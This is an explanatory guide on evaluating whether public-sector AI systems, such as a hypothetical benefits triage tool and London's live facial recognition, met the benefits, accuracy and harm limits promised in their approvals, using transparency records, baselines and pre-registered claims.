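# Checking whether deployed AI systems delivered what their approvals promised

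## What an approval promises and what a follow-up evaluation checks

Public bodies use AI systems to rank patients by urgency, flag suspect benefit claims, predict which pupils will drop out and draft office documents. Before such a system goes into use, somebody decides to buy, authorise or switch it on, and justifies the decision in writing. Here, *approval* means that decision and the documents behind it. A *promise* is any benefit, limit on harm or condition of use that the documents state or rely on. A *follow-up evaluation* is a study, done once the system is in use, of whether the promises came true.

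Such studies are needed because public bodies use these systems widely, yet little is known about their effects. In *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026) call the evidence that automated decision systems improve social outcomes "slim or inconsistent at best".

### One system, from business case to daily use

A hypothetical benefits office pays emergency hardship grants. It receives about 1,000 claims each month, roughly 100 of them from people in urgent trouble, such as a family close to eviction. Caseworkers open claims in order of arrival, so the urgent ones wait as long as the rest, 12 days on average. A supplier offers a triage tool that scores each claim form and marks any claim above a set score as "urgent". Caseworkers would then open the marked claims first.

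The office manager writes a business case. Officials call this stage appraisal, which the Greater London Authority's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review* describes as assessing the costs, benefits and risks of different options. The manager compares the tool with hiring two more caseworkers and with doing nothing, and writes that the tool will cut the wait for urgent claimants from 12 days to 8. The manager also includes an accuracy figure from the supplier's brochure.

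Because a missed claim could leave somebody homeless, the office also wants a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The safety case comes with a *hazard log*, a running list of the ways the system could cause harm, with the controls and the remaining risk for each. One hazard is that the tool overlooks urgent claims from people who write poor English, and the control is that a caseworker skims the unmarked claims every Friday. The number of urgent claims the caseworker finds can serve as a *safety indicator*, a quantity measured while the system is in use that shows whether a claim made in the safety case still holds.

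A director signs the approval, and the office publishes a *transparency record*, a public entry in which a government body describes an algorithmic system it uses. The tool goes live in March. Within weeks its marks are a routine part of the queue, and the project team has moved on to other work. Two years later an *audit office*, such as the UK's National Audit Office, may take an interest. Audit offices are independent public bodies that examine government spending and performance. How much the auditors can find out will depend heavily on what the manager wrote down before launch and what anyone measured.

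### Four kinds of promise

The documents for the hardship tool contain promises of four kinds.

| Kind of promise | In the hardship office | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Urgent claimants wait 8 days instead of 12 | The wait stays at 12, or falls for some other reason |
| Accuracy | The tool marks 90 of every 100 urgent claims | It marks 70 |
| Limit on harm | The tool misses no larger a share of urgent claims from people writing in a second language | It misses 10% of urgent claims overall and 30% of theirs |
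| Condition of use | A caseworker skims all unmarked claims every Friday | The Friday skim lapses in the summer holidays |

An AI system can save time, save money or improve results for the people a service deals with. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found that most studies of AI in the public sector concentrate on time savings or cost reductions and leave out service quality, equity and citizens' experience. Civil Service World reported on the institute's briefing in *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'*.

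A system can keep one promise in a way that undermines another. In the hardship office, every claim the tool marks as urgent moves ahead of the unmarked claims, so an urgent claimant whom the tool misses now waits behind people who used to be further back. The average wait for urgent claimants can fall while those the tool misses wait longer, and the average alone would not show this.

Conditions of use are easy to treat as paperwork, which I think is a mistake, though the wording of most approvals invites it.

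The office approved the tool, which misses one urgent claim in ten, because a person would skim the claims each Friday to find the missed ones. Once the skims stop, a premise of the safety argument is no longer true, whether or not anyone has been harmed yet.

### Checks that people mistake for a follow-up evaluation

Testing before launch can catch a bad tool before it affects anyone. But it measures accuracy only on the test cases, and can't show how the tool will perform on other cases or what staff will do with it. The Epic Sepsis Model, widely used in American hospitals, warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It reportedly scored a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it more than 80% of the time (an "area under the curve" above 0.80, where 0.5 is guessing). *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues,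 2025) recounts that when outside researchers checked the model on hospital patients, it missed 67% of those with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients. Newer systems have the same problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

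Technical monitoring, like a follow-up evaluation, takes place after launch. Engineers track error rates, outages and shifts in the tool's scores to see whether it still behaves as it did in testing. These measures don't show whether a family got its money in time. Managers often track the promised benefit as well, a practice known as benefits management. The UK government's *Magenta Book* (2026), the central manual on evaluation, distinguishes this from evaluation because it tracks the size of a change without examining the cause.

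User counts are most informative when they are low. If caseworkers never open the marked claims first, the tool cannot have shortened anyone's wait by changing the order of claims. An evaluator can conclude much less from high use, because staff may consult a tool all day without changing their decisions.

Satisfaction surveys measure whether people like a system and find it relevant, which affects whether they keep using it. Two British trials, of training courses rather than AI systems, illustrate how people can respond well to a programme without evidence of better results. The Cabinet Office (2026) reports that 60% of participants in an online digital skills programme for senior officials thought it relevant to their role, but the trial found no evidence of higher self-reported productivity. The productivity measures were new and unvalidated, so the trial does not prove that the course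 had no effect. In the other trial, a course on evaluation methods made participants significantly more confident about teaching the subject but did not significantly increase their technical knowledge.

### Baseline, counterfactual and outcome

An *outcome* is what changes for people or budgets, not how accurate the model is or how often staff use it. In the hardship office, the outcome is how long urgent claimants wait. Its *baseline*, the level before launch, is 12 days. Three months after launch, the wait is 8 days, the figure forecast in the business case, and the manager reports success.

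But claims for hardship grants fall every spring, when heating bills shrink. Over the same months, the wait in neighbouring offices without the tool fell from 13 days to 10. If the first office had followed the same course without the tool, its wait would also have dropped by 3 days, to 9. This 9-day wait is the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened over the same period without the system.

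- Change since the baseline: 12 − 8 = 4 days
- Effect of the tool: 9 − 8 = 1 day

Statisticians write a person's outcome with an intervention as Y(1) and without it as Y(0), and define the average effect as the mean of Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person at the same time, so every follow-up evaluation of a benefit has to estimate the missing one.

Seasons are only one source of error. Pretrial detention in New Jersey fell sharply after the state introduced algorithmic risk assessment of defendants, but Liu and colleagues warn that such successes are hard to separate from wider reforms in how prosecutors work. They also point out that an office without a predictive model would still set priorities somehow, often by a manual rule. The hardship office, for example, could have added a box to the form for claimants with an eviction date. If that would also have saved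 a day, the case for buying the tool looks much weaker.

Evaluators have two main ways to estimate a counterfactual. In a *randomised trial*, they randomly assign the system to some cases, staff or sites, so that the groups with and without it differ on average only in having it. The College of Policing, in its advice to police forces on AI tools, calls this the most robust method. A *quasi-experimental study* uses a comparison without random assignment, such as the one with the neighbouring offices above. The one-day estimate in that example depends on the assumption that all the offices would have changed by the same amount without the system.

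### From accurate output to changed outcome

A tool that finds 90% of urgent claims might save only a day, because predictions have no effect until someone acts on them. Raji and colleagues describe a chain in which a model produces a risk score, a threshold turns the score into a category such as "urgent", a member of staff makes a decision, and the decision affects the person. The organisation shapes the whole chain by setting rules about who sees the score and what they may do in response.

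In the hardship office, the tool marks 90 of the month's 100 urgent claims. Caseworkers have seen many false alarms, so they open only 60% of those 90 early, or 54 claims. Another team must then do a bank check before payment. That team handles claims in order of arrival, and half of the 54 lose their head start there. The other 27 people get their money sooner. If each is paid about four days earlier, the average wait across all 100 claims falls by about one day.

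Real systems have failed at different points along the chain. The sepsis model was weak at the first step, and its many alerts threatened the next, because staff who hear too many alarms stop responding. In a large pilot that Liu and colleagues describe, randomly selected employment caseworkers could see a tool's suggestions about the best programme for each jobseeker. They largely ignored the suggestions, so even excellent ones could have changed little.

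Staff can also follow a tool too closely. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians each completed 16 rounds of dermatology questions with a language model's help. The invitation did not mention that some of the model's answers were wrong. The physicians became more accurate, but they also relied on wrong answers. Even when an approval makes human review a condition of use, a reviewer can be present at every decision and still let the tool's errors through.

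The last link, from staff action to outcome, depends on whether the action works. In an example from Raji and colleagues, a forecast of rain is enough to decide whether to take an umbrella, because everyone knows that umbrellas keep people dry. Nobody is as sure what will keep a struggling pupil in school. An observational study of Wisconsin's dropout warning system suggested weak or null effects on pupils' success. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, data-driven advising raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. That result is for the whole advising programme, so a college that bought only the predictions would have no reason to expect the same gain.

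An evaluator who measures only the final outcome may learn that a promise wasn't met but not which step went wrong. With records of what the tool marked, what staff did next and when the money arrived, the hardship office would know whether to adjust the threshold, talk to its caseworkers or change the order of the bank checks.

### What the UK government asks evaluators to do

The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, last updated in July 2025, gives the most direct official instructions for this work. It supplements the Magenta Book and comes from the Evaluation Task Force (2026), a joint unit of the Treasury and the Cabinet Office. Impact evaluation here means finding out whether, how far, how and why an intervention had its intended effects. The guidance does not cover tests against technical benchmarks, and it acknowledges that few impact evaluations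 of AI exist.

Planning for the evaluation should begin while the system is still being designed. The evaluator first writes a "theory of change", an account of how the system is supposed to produce its results, the assumptions behind each step and the harms that might follow. The evaluator then collects baseline data and describes precisely how the service worked before the system was introduced. Evaluators should consider a randomised trial first and rule it out only if it is infeasible or inappropriate. Trials are easier for software than for a new road, because managers can control who gets access and when. Whatever the method, the report should describe the comparison group, and the sample should be large enough to show whether effects differ between groups. Because AI systems keep changing, evaluators should repeat the evaluation after full roll-out and record which model was in use.

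One of the four invented cases in the guidance also shows how easily a check on harm can go wrong. A department randomly gives some grant officers a tool that flags possible fraud. Each group handles about 20,000 applications. Officers with the tool reject 10% and the others 5%, a difference of 1,000 applications, and the same share of rejections is overturned on appeal in both groups. The UK government authors infer that the extra rejections did not lead to more legitimate applicants being refused. But the group with the tool rejected twice as many applications, so the same share means twice as many overturned rejections. If appeals overturned 4% in each group, 80 applicants would have been wrongly refused with the tool and 40 without it, not counting those who never appealed, a gap the authors mention. Whether the tool met the approval's terms on harm depends on whether the approval set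 a limit per rejection or per application.

The business case is the place to settle such wording. The UK government's Magenta Book tells departments to put their evaluation plans in the business case and to make sure they can later measure the costs and benefits in the appraisal. The Cabinet Office now requires every business case for spending that needs its approval to include a proportionate evaluation plan or a justification for having none.

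## Finding the promises in transparency records and approval documents

The manager of the hardship office can read in the business case that urgent claimants would wait 8 days instead of 12. A journalist or a claimants' charity must first find out that the tool exists, then work out who approved it and what they expected. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Transparency mechanisms for UK public-sector algorithmic decision-making systems* (2020) called the routes to such information a "fragmented landscape". The UK has since built up a central collection of transparency records. These help outsiders learn that a tool exists, but the promised figures may appear only in the approval documents.

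### Where officials write promises down

The business case is the best source for a promised benefit, because its author had to justify the cost. It should also give the baseline and the options the public body rejected. It may omit the source of a supplier's accuracy figure, as with the brochure figure in the hardship office. Public bodies seldom publish business cases for purchases this small, so an outsider usually has to ask for them.

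Tenders and contracts are easier to find. The government's Find a Tender service now provides structured data on spending under the Procurement Act 2023, as Trendall reports in *Six months on, how is the digital roadmap progressing?* (2026). A tender sets out what the buyer wanted, and a contract sets out what the supplier owes the buyer. The supplier's obligations may differ from what the buyer promised the public. A supplier could keep the triage tool running for 99.5% of working hours, as its contract required, while urgent claimants still waited 12 days. Public copies of contracts often have prices and technical details blacked out.

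Departments also publish lists of payments over £25,000, which can show whether a body is still paying for a tool. The UK government's *Transparency and freedom of information releases* page has these lists and some finished evaluations. One covers the Department for Business and Trade's trial of Redbox, an AI tool for officials, from December 2024 to March 2025. It's worth looking there before starting a new check.

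Impact assessments are better for finding promised limits on harm and conditions of use. A data protection impact assessment covers what personal data a system uses and how the organisation will protect it. An equality impact assessment predicts effects on groups such as disabled people or women. Both usually describe safeguards that an outsider can later ask about, such as a human review of every refusal. Neither is a good source for the size of a promised benefit.

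Promises in ministerial announcements are the easiest to find but often the hardest to test. In a December 2024 UK government press release, ministers said that the Foreign Office was using AI to give Britons information "more quickly" when they need help abroad. To test that, a checker would need to know how long people waited before the Foreign Office used AI. No result could contradict the vaguer claim Trendall quotes from the government's digital roadmap, that its AI projects are "already showing their potential to deliver wide-scale impact across public services".

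### Asking under freedom of information law

The Freedom of Information Act 2000 lets anyone ask most UK public bodies for information they hold, and a body normally has 20 working days to answer. Requests work best when they name documents and dates, since a request for everything about AI invites a refusal on grounds of cost. For the hardship tool, an outsider could ask for:

- the business case the director signed, with its annexes
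- the supplier's test results that the office relied on
- the average wait for urgent claims in each month, from a year before launch to the present
- any review of the tool since launch

The last two items could supply much of the evidence for a follow-up evaluation. If the office replies that it holds no monthly waiting times, the requester learns that the office can't currently show that the wait fell.

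A body can withhold some information, for example to protect commercial interests or national security. A request may also fail because only the supplier has the test results. But even a short answer can be useful. When somebody asked about police entries in the UK's transparency collection, the *Response* from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) confirmed that police forces had submitted only two, both already public. Researchers have also used information requests to ask about safety cases in the NHS.

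### The UK standard, field by field

Public bodies write their records on a template called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), first published in November 2021. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* (2021) has two tiers. Tier 1 is a short summary for the general public. Tier 2 has eight further sheets for specialists such as journalists and researchers. The main fields for finding promises, as described in the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023) guidance, are these:

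| Field | What the body writes | Use in a follow-up evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What the tool is for | Use for another purpose may break a condition |
| Benefit | The gains the body expects | The main promise, sometimes with a number |
| Previous process | How staff did the work before | A description of the old service, though not necessarily a measured baseline |
| Alternatives considered | Options the body rejected | Ideas about what would have happened without the tool |
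| Process integration and human review | How staff use the output and when they can override it | Conditions of use |
| Frequency and scale | How many decisions the tool affects | A total to set errors against |
| Model performance | Measures the body has chosen, including fairness tests | Accuracy promises and some limits on harm |
| Maintenance | When and how the body will review the tool | A promise to look again |
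| Impact assessments | Titles, dates, and summaries or links | Further documents to read or request |
| Risks | What could go wrong and what the body does about it | Limits on harm, in less detail than a hazard log |

The scope field can also rule out uses. OECD OPSI's *Algorithmic Transparency Standard in a standard format iteration 2* (2022) defines it as covering both what the tool "has been designed for" and what it has not been designed for. If a benefits office wrote "not for deciding whether to pay a claim", outsiders would have a clear condition to check.

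The guidance includes a record for an invented council that uses a tool to allocate about 3,000 secondary school places a year. In the benefit field, the council expects to save five full-time employees four weeks' work each and to reduce the error rate. A checker could compare the promised time saving with staff time records. The record gives no past error rate and no target, so the checker would have to reconstruct the old rate before judging whether errors had fallen.

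The council's performance field is more precise. The council will reconfigure the model if "demographic parity", a measure of how far the allocation of preferred schools is independent of sex or religion, falls below 0.85. One common way to calculate parity is to divide the lower group's success rate by the higher group's. By that method, if 80% of girls got a preferred school, the council would reconfigure the model if fewer than 68% of boys did.

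No field in this guidance covers whether the expected benefits arrived. An early schema, the UK government's *Algorithmic transparency data standard*, defines the benefit field as what the tool "is expected to deliver". The model performance field comes closest to covering results. The government added it in 2022 so that teams could set out the measures they use, according to the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Developing the Algorithmic Transparency Standard in the open* (2022). The invented council goes further than the guidance requires by counting human overrides and successful appeals, and by linking to graphs of parity before and since the tool's introduction.

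The government released version 4 of the template in May 2025. The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) describes clearer prompts, a reorganised data section and a better fit with off-the-shelf tools and language models. It mentions no new field for results.

Before publication, a central team checks that the language is accessible and that the body has completed all applicable fields. The UK government guidance states that this is "not an assurance exercise for the tool itself", and nobody in the process tests whether the tool saves 20 person-weeks.

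UK public bodies publish a record when a tool is in a pilot or in full use, and the government recommends that they review the record every few months. Earlier dated versions stay in an archive, so an outsider can compare them and ask why, for example, a benefit of "20 person-weeks" later became "improved efficiency". Readers can also filter the government's *Algorithmic transparency records* site by phase, including "Retired". A retired tool is a good candidate for an information request, because somebody decided to stop using it and may have written down why.

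### Who must publish, and what they can leave out

The UK government made its algorithmic transparency standard mandatory for central government in February 2024. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) covers ministerial and non-ministerial departments, and arm's-length bodies (agencies that work at some distance from ministers) that provide frontline services or routinely deal with the public. Councils and police forces can publish records voluntarily. Camden Council, for instance, has a record for RentSense, which helps it find tenants who are falling behind on rent.

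A tool is in scope for the transparency records if it significantly influences decisions that affect the public or interacts with the public directly. That includes a tool that scores people's priority for a service, but not Microsoft Copilot when individual officials use it to summarise internal meetings. The records are therefore a poor place to look for one of the most common promises about AI in government, that it will save office staff time.

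The government models its exemptions on freedom of information law. A body considers how it would respond if somebody requested its full internal record. If it would release everything, it publishes everything. If it would black out some details, it removes them or describes them more generally. It publishes nothing only if it would refuse even to confirm that the tool exists. The government warns bodies to take care with the commercial exemption and expects suppliers to accept this degree of openness.

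The UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025) requires bodies seeking approval for certain higher-risk digital spending to explain how they are meeting the commitment to publish. But "answering 'no' will not lead to an automatic rejection", and neither this guidance nor the scope policy sets a penalty for failing to publish.

### How many records there are

The number of records has grown quickly since the rule came in. In May 2025 the Government Digital Service counted 59, 53 of them added in the previous 12 months. By April 2026 there were 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. Tesseract's undated *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* gives the highest count, 136 records from 73 public bodies. These bodies average fewer than two records each, and the science department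 and the Department for Work and Pensions have the most, with six each.

Calculating a compliance rate from these counts requires knowing how many tools should have records. In its digital roadmap, the UK government reports that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for all the in-scope tools identified as of March 2025. That leaves out arm's-length bodies, later tools and any that departments failed to identify. When a parliamentarian asked in February 2026 whether the government kept a register of its AI systems, the minister Ian Murray pointed to these records (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026).

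The government also reports that the Government Digital Service evaluated the records in March 2026, analysing how well they increase public understanding of, and trust in, the government's use of algorithmic tools. The roadmap mentions "insights" from this work but gives no findings. Trendall counted the commitment as met in July 2026, again without findings, and the UK government's *Roadmap quarterly report* (2026) for January to March omits the evaluation. Because the evaluation was about understanding and trust, even a good result would not show that the tools had met their targets.

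### What an outsider could check from three real records

The Government Digital Service has published one-line descriptions of several records, and even these contain promises. The benefit and performance fields of the full records are the next place to look for figures.

The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency's MOT Risk Rating tool helps the agency spot possible rule breaches by the garages that carry out Britain's annual roadworthiness test, and decide which garages to visit first. The promise is that inspectors will find more problems per visit than if they chose garages another way. To check this, an outsider could ask for the number of visits and the number that found a breach, by risk band and year, including years before the tool was introduced. If inspectors now visit only garages rated high-risk, the figures can't show what they are missing at other garages.

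The Warm Home Discount tool lets the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero issue rebates on energy bills automatically. Recipients don't have to do anything, and the rebates should reach vulnerable people who might not have known to apply. An outsider could check the first promise by asking how many eligible households still had to phone or send in evidence. To check the second, they would need the share of eligible households that received a rebate before and after automation. The total number of rebates is not enough because it would also rise if the government widened eligibility.

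The Foreign Office's consular tool suggests guidance and services to British nationals abroad, 24 hours a day, without a phone call to the local consulate. A checker could use server logs to see whether it was always available. But someone who has lost a passport might read the suggestions and phone anyway, so the checker would also want monthly call numbers from before and after launch to see whether the tool replaces calls. To test whether it helps people "more quickly", as ministers promised, the checker would want the time from first contact to a usable answer.

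### How Australia, the United States and Canada do it

Each Australian agency publishes a single statement covering all its use of AI, which makes it harder to match a promise to a particular tool. These statements became mandatory in February 2025. ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) described a compliance study led by researchers at the University of Sydney. They found no statement for 30 bodies potentially covered by the policy, though the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which runs the policy, considered these bodies out of scope. Some of the statements they found broke the government's rules on content, and very few were accessible through the clear, direct link the DTA recommends.

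A statement must cover eight elements, including why the agency uses AI, whether the public deals with it directly and how the agency monitors it. APS AI Tracker's *Australian Digital Health Agency* page records all eight as present in that agency's statement. An agency could cover all eight without reporting any results, because the standard requires a description of monitoring measures but not of their findings.

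Some statements contain checkable promises. According to APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services* page, the department added a commitment in early 2026 that every AI use would have approved performance indicators "to track outcomes and effectiveness". An outsider can now ask for the indicators and the latest figures. Statements can also change substantially between visits. APS AI Tracker's *Office of the Australian Information Commissioner* page records that in October 2026 the regulator dropped its claim to use no AI and disclosed several uses, but left a placeholder instead of the update's date. Language models write the tracker's summaries, so readers should check the original wording before relying on them.

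The US federal government lists individual uses of AI in an annual inventory. The 2025 edition has 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, up from 1,757 uses the year before (Sidhu and Merluzzi, 2026, *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value*). That is about 64 per agency, roughly 30 times the British figure, but the gap overstates the difference in openness because roughly half of recent US entries concern internal functions such as finance and human resources, many of which the UK rules would leave out.

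Sidhu and Merluzzi would prefer governments to track faster approvals and fewer wrongful denials rather than the number of AI tools in use. Their example is Wisconsin, where a state department used AI to shorten waits for occupational licences. The department issued 35% more licences in 2023 and 2024 than in any earlier two-year period. The number of licences issued is closer to an outcome than the number of tools, but part of the rise could have come from more applications or other changes at the department.

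Under Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department fills in a questionnaire before a system goes into use. The answers place the system at one of four impact levels, and the department must publish the result. Higher levels carry stricter conditions, and at the top two a human must make the final decision. An outsider can therefore read the conditions and ask whether staff still meet them. But the department answers the questionnaire itself, before anyone has seen the system at work.

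Local tools may not appear in any of these national collections. The Global Partnership on AI's *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (2024) lists other repositories, including some that local governments, universities and civil society organisations maintain. Amsterdam, for example, has its own register.

### Are the records worth having?

Supporters of the records see them as routine groundwork. *Designing transparency for government AI* argues that secrecy made several scandals worse, including the one over the algorithm that estimated British pupils' exam grades in 2020. Outsiders might have spotted some of the risks before the systems did harm if the bodies involved had shared information early. The records can serve this purpose even if few members of the public read them. BritainThinks' research on the standard, *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, found that people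 expected journalists and researchers to examine the information on their behalf.

Critics reply that a body can describe a system fully and still offer no evidence that it works. The Open Government Partnership's *State of the Evidence Algorithmic Transparency* (2023) reports that some researchers think transparency should include ways to evaluate a system, so that people have grounds to approve or reject its use. The Australian researchers want their government's standard rewritten so that agencies can't comply "formally" while saying nothing meaningful. *Exploring Police Perspectives on Algorithmic Transparency* (Zilka, Ashurst and colleagues, 2023) leaves open whether, in British policing, the UK standard improves the quality of the technology or helps anyone assess whether its use is lawful.

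The critics are right that a record proves very little about results. The body that runs the tool writes the record and chooses the performance measures, and the central team doesn't test the claims. But a record tells outsiders that the tool exists and gives its name, its owner and often its supplier, so they can request the business case. The government could make the records much more useful by adding a dated field for results next to the one for expected benefits. The hardship office would then have to enter its latest waiting time beside the promised 8 days, or leave the field visibly blank.

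## Writing each promise as a claim that can fail

No figure the office entered in a results field could contradict a promise such as "improved efficiency". So before collecting evidence, a checker rewrites the promise as a claim that could turn out to be false. The claim needs an outcome, a population, a size of change, a comparison, a date, a data source and a result that would count as failure.

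### Rewriting two vague promises

For the ministers' claim that AI helps the Foreign Office inform Britons abroad "more quickly", the outcome is the time from first contact to a usable answer. The safer population to use is everyone who got in touch about, say, a lost passport. If the checker counts only people whose questions the tool answered, that leaves out those who gave up on it and phoned the consulate, and makes the service look faster than it is.

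The ministers gave no size, so the checker has to propose one and admit to having done so. Suppose people used to wait four hours on average, and the checker settles on a cut of one hour. The comparison could be with consulates that don't have the tool yet. If they all got it at once, the same months of the previous year are a weaker substitute. A full year of data takes in both the summer rush and the quiet months, and the waiting times can come from phone and web logs. The finished claim might be:

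> In the year after launch, people who report a lost passport to a consulate with the tool will get a usable answer at least one hour sooner on average than people who report one to a similar consulate without it. A smaller difference, measured from phone and web logs, counts as failure.

The second promise is a limit on harm. Suppose the hardship office's approval states that the triage tool "will treat all claimants fairly". The checker tests this for people who write in a second language, and assumes they make 240 of the year's 1,200 urgent claims.

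| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Share of urgent claims that the tool fails to mark |
| Population | Urgent claims from people writing in a second language |
| Size of change | At most 5 percentage points above the share for other claimants |
| Comparison | Everyone else's urgent claims in the same months |
| Date | The first 12 months of use |
| Data source | Urgent claims that caseworkers find in the Friday skims |
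| Failure | A gap of more than 5 points |

If the tool misses 10% of other people's urgent claims, it may miss up to 15% of this group's, or 36 of the 240. The data source is the weak point, because when the office skips Friday skims, caseworkers find fewer missed claims and the tool appears to improve. The checker should add that the promise counts as untested if the office skips more than four skims in the year.

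### Live facial recognition in London

London's Metropolitan Police uses cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, mostly of wanted people. The software gives each comparison a score and raises an alert if the score reaches a set threshold. Officers then decide whether to stop the person. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more people on the list.

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the software in 2022. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes how 405 volunteers walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff among members of the public. The laboratory later replayed the video against a watchlist of about 178,000 faces, far larger than any the police used, to make rare errors show up. At a threshold of 0.60, the software raised 12 false alerts in about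 4,000 passes. False alerts rise roughly in proportion to the size of the list, so Mansfield divided the rate by 17.8 to get an estimate of 0.017% for a list of 10,000, or about one false alert for every 6,000 people.

The force said the results of this test had given it the confidence to resume using the cameras after a pause (Biometric Update, *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*). The force's latest annual report covers September 2024 to September 2025. For that period, the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports more than 3 million faces and 10 false alerts, and Jacques's *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (2025) reports 2,077 alerts in total.

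A testable version of the promise is that the force's logs for those 12 months would record no more than one false alert per 6,000 faces. More than 500 false alerts in 3 million faces would count as failure.

- Observed rate: 10 ÷ 3,000,000 = 0.0003%, or about 1 in 300,000
- Tested rate: 1 in 6,000
- Observed compared with tested: 50 times lower

The claim passes easily. But the same ten errors are 0.5% of the 2,077 alerts, and critics often use the rate per alert. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, counted 150 false matches among the 175 the force had obtained since 2016. The rate per face measures the risk to a passer-by, while the rate per alert measures how far an officer can trust an alert. Whoever writes the claim has to specify one of them, or each side can choose the figure it prefers.

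The fifty-fold gap is also partly a product of different settings. Jacques reports that the force typically uses a threshold of 0.64.

| | Test at 0.60 | Test at 0.64 | In use, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alerts | 12 in 4,000 passes | 0 in 4,000 passes | 10 in 3 million faces |
| Rate | 1 in 6,000, for a list of 10,000 | Below 1 in 25,000, for a list of 10,000 | About 1 in 300,000 |
| Listed people recognised | 89% | 79% | Unknown |

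The test at 0.64 is the fairer comparison, but it was too small to predict a rate as low as the one in use, because zero errors in 4,000 passes is consistent with a wide range of rates. The laboratory did assess false matches at 0.64 and found none, although Peter Fussey, a professor who had studied the force's earlier trials, objected that it had not, according to Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts*. He was right to doubt how much the test could show at that setting.

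Watchlists have grown too. The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) puts the list at about 17,000 people. For a list that long, the test at 0.64 would imply fewer than about 200 false alerts in 3 million faces, so ten false alerts is still well within that limit.

More recent figures are similar. The rows of the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), up to 16 October, add up to 17 false alerts in about 4.65 million faces, or 1 in 270,000. The log also lists about 50 alerts as true but "unconfirmed". If all of these were wrong, the rate would be about 1 in 70,000, which is still within the system's tested limit.

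### What the London counts leave out

Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in 2024–25 were Black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. To calculate a false-alert rate for Black Londoners, a checker would need to know how many Black people walked past the cameras. But the deployment log doesn't break down faces by ethnicity, and the system deletes the biometric data of people who don't match.

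The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Its significance depends on the missing number, how many of the people scanned were Black. If half were Black, chance alone would produce eight or more Black people among ten false alerts about once in 18 times, but if a quarter were, about once in 2,400. On this simple test, the imbalance is not significant only if nearly half or more of the people scanned were Black. Even a clear imbalance would not identify the cause, because the make-up of the watchlist also affects who gets a false alert.

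The counts also leave out people on the watchlist who walked past without triggering an alert. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) says that a force can measure these misses only by "seeding", or putting known people, such as its own staff, on a test watchlist and sending them past the cameras. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.64 with other settings unchanged cut the recognition rate from 85% to 79%. (The 89% in the table came from looser face-detection settings.) If the rate was also 79% on London's streets, and the year's 2,067 other alerts were all correct, there would have been about 550 misses. The true number could be higher, because the laboratory had asked its volunteers not to look down at their phones.

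### Fixing the claim before anyone sees the results

A checker who sees the results before writing the claim can pick the outcome, group or month that makes a system look good or bad, perhaps without noticing. With 20 independent comparisons and no real effects, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

The National Physical Laboratory agreed its test strategy in April 2022, three months before filming, and set its significance level at 5% in advance. At the 0.60 threshold, the software recognised Black women on 83% of passes and everyone else on 90%. The probability of a gap at least that large by chance was 5.1%, just above the cut-off, so Mansfield reported no significant difference. Readers would have had little reason to believe that finding if the laboratory had chosen the cut-off afterwards.

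The laboratory's rule had a different weakness. It treated a system as equitable if the differences between groups were not statistically significant, which makes a small test easier to pass than a large one. A limit on the size of the gap avoids this problem. If the limit had been 5 percentage points, the 7-point gap would have prompted a larger test of Black women's results.

To register a claim, the office files a dated copy where the project team can't quietly change it. Medical researchers use public registries for their trials. A public body could attach the claim to the business case, publish it in the transparency record or send it to the audit office. Under the UK government guidance on evaluating AI, plans should be flexible enough to cope with changes to the system. A registered claim can allow for this if the team dates and explains each amendment and makes it before looking at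 the data affected.

Many checkers start after the results are out, but they can still take the claim from documents written before launch and disclose what they already knew. In the London claim above, for example, the tested rate dates from 2023, but the choice to count errors per face came after the ten false alerts were public.

### When the approval gave no number

Some approvals promise only that a tool "will save caseworkers time". The checker can then work out the break-even benefit, which is the smallest gain that would cover the cost. Suppose the hardship office's tool costs £60,000 a year, including the licence, training and the Friday skims, and an hour of a caseworker's time costs £25. The tool must save 2,400 hours a year to break even, which is 12 minutes per claim if the office handles 12,000 claims a year.

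The checker should label the 12-minute figure "reconstructed from cost, not stated in the approval". If the tool saves only 8 minutes, it has not paid for itself through staff time, but the manager has not broken a promise, because nobody promised 12 minutes.

A shorter wait for a grant has no obvious price, but the office can estimate one from the cost of an option it rejected. If two more caseworkers would have cost £80,000 and cut the wait by four days, each day saved would have cost £20,000. The tool costs £60,000, so it needs to cut the wait by three days to match that rate.

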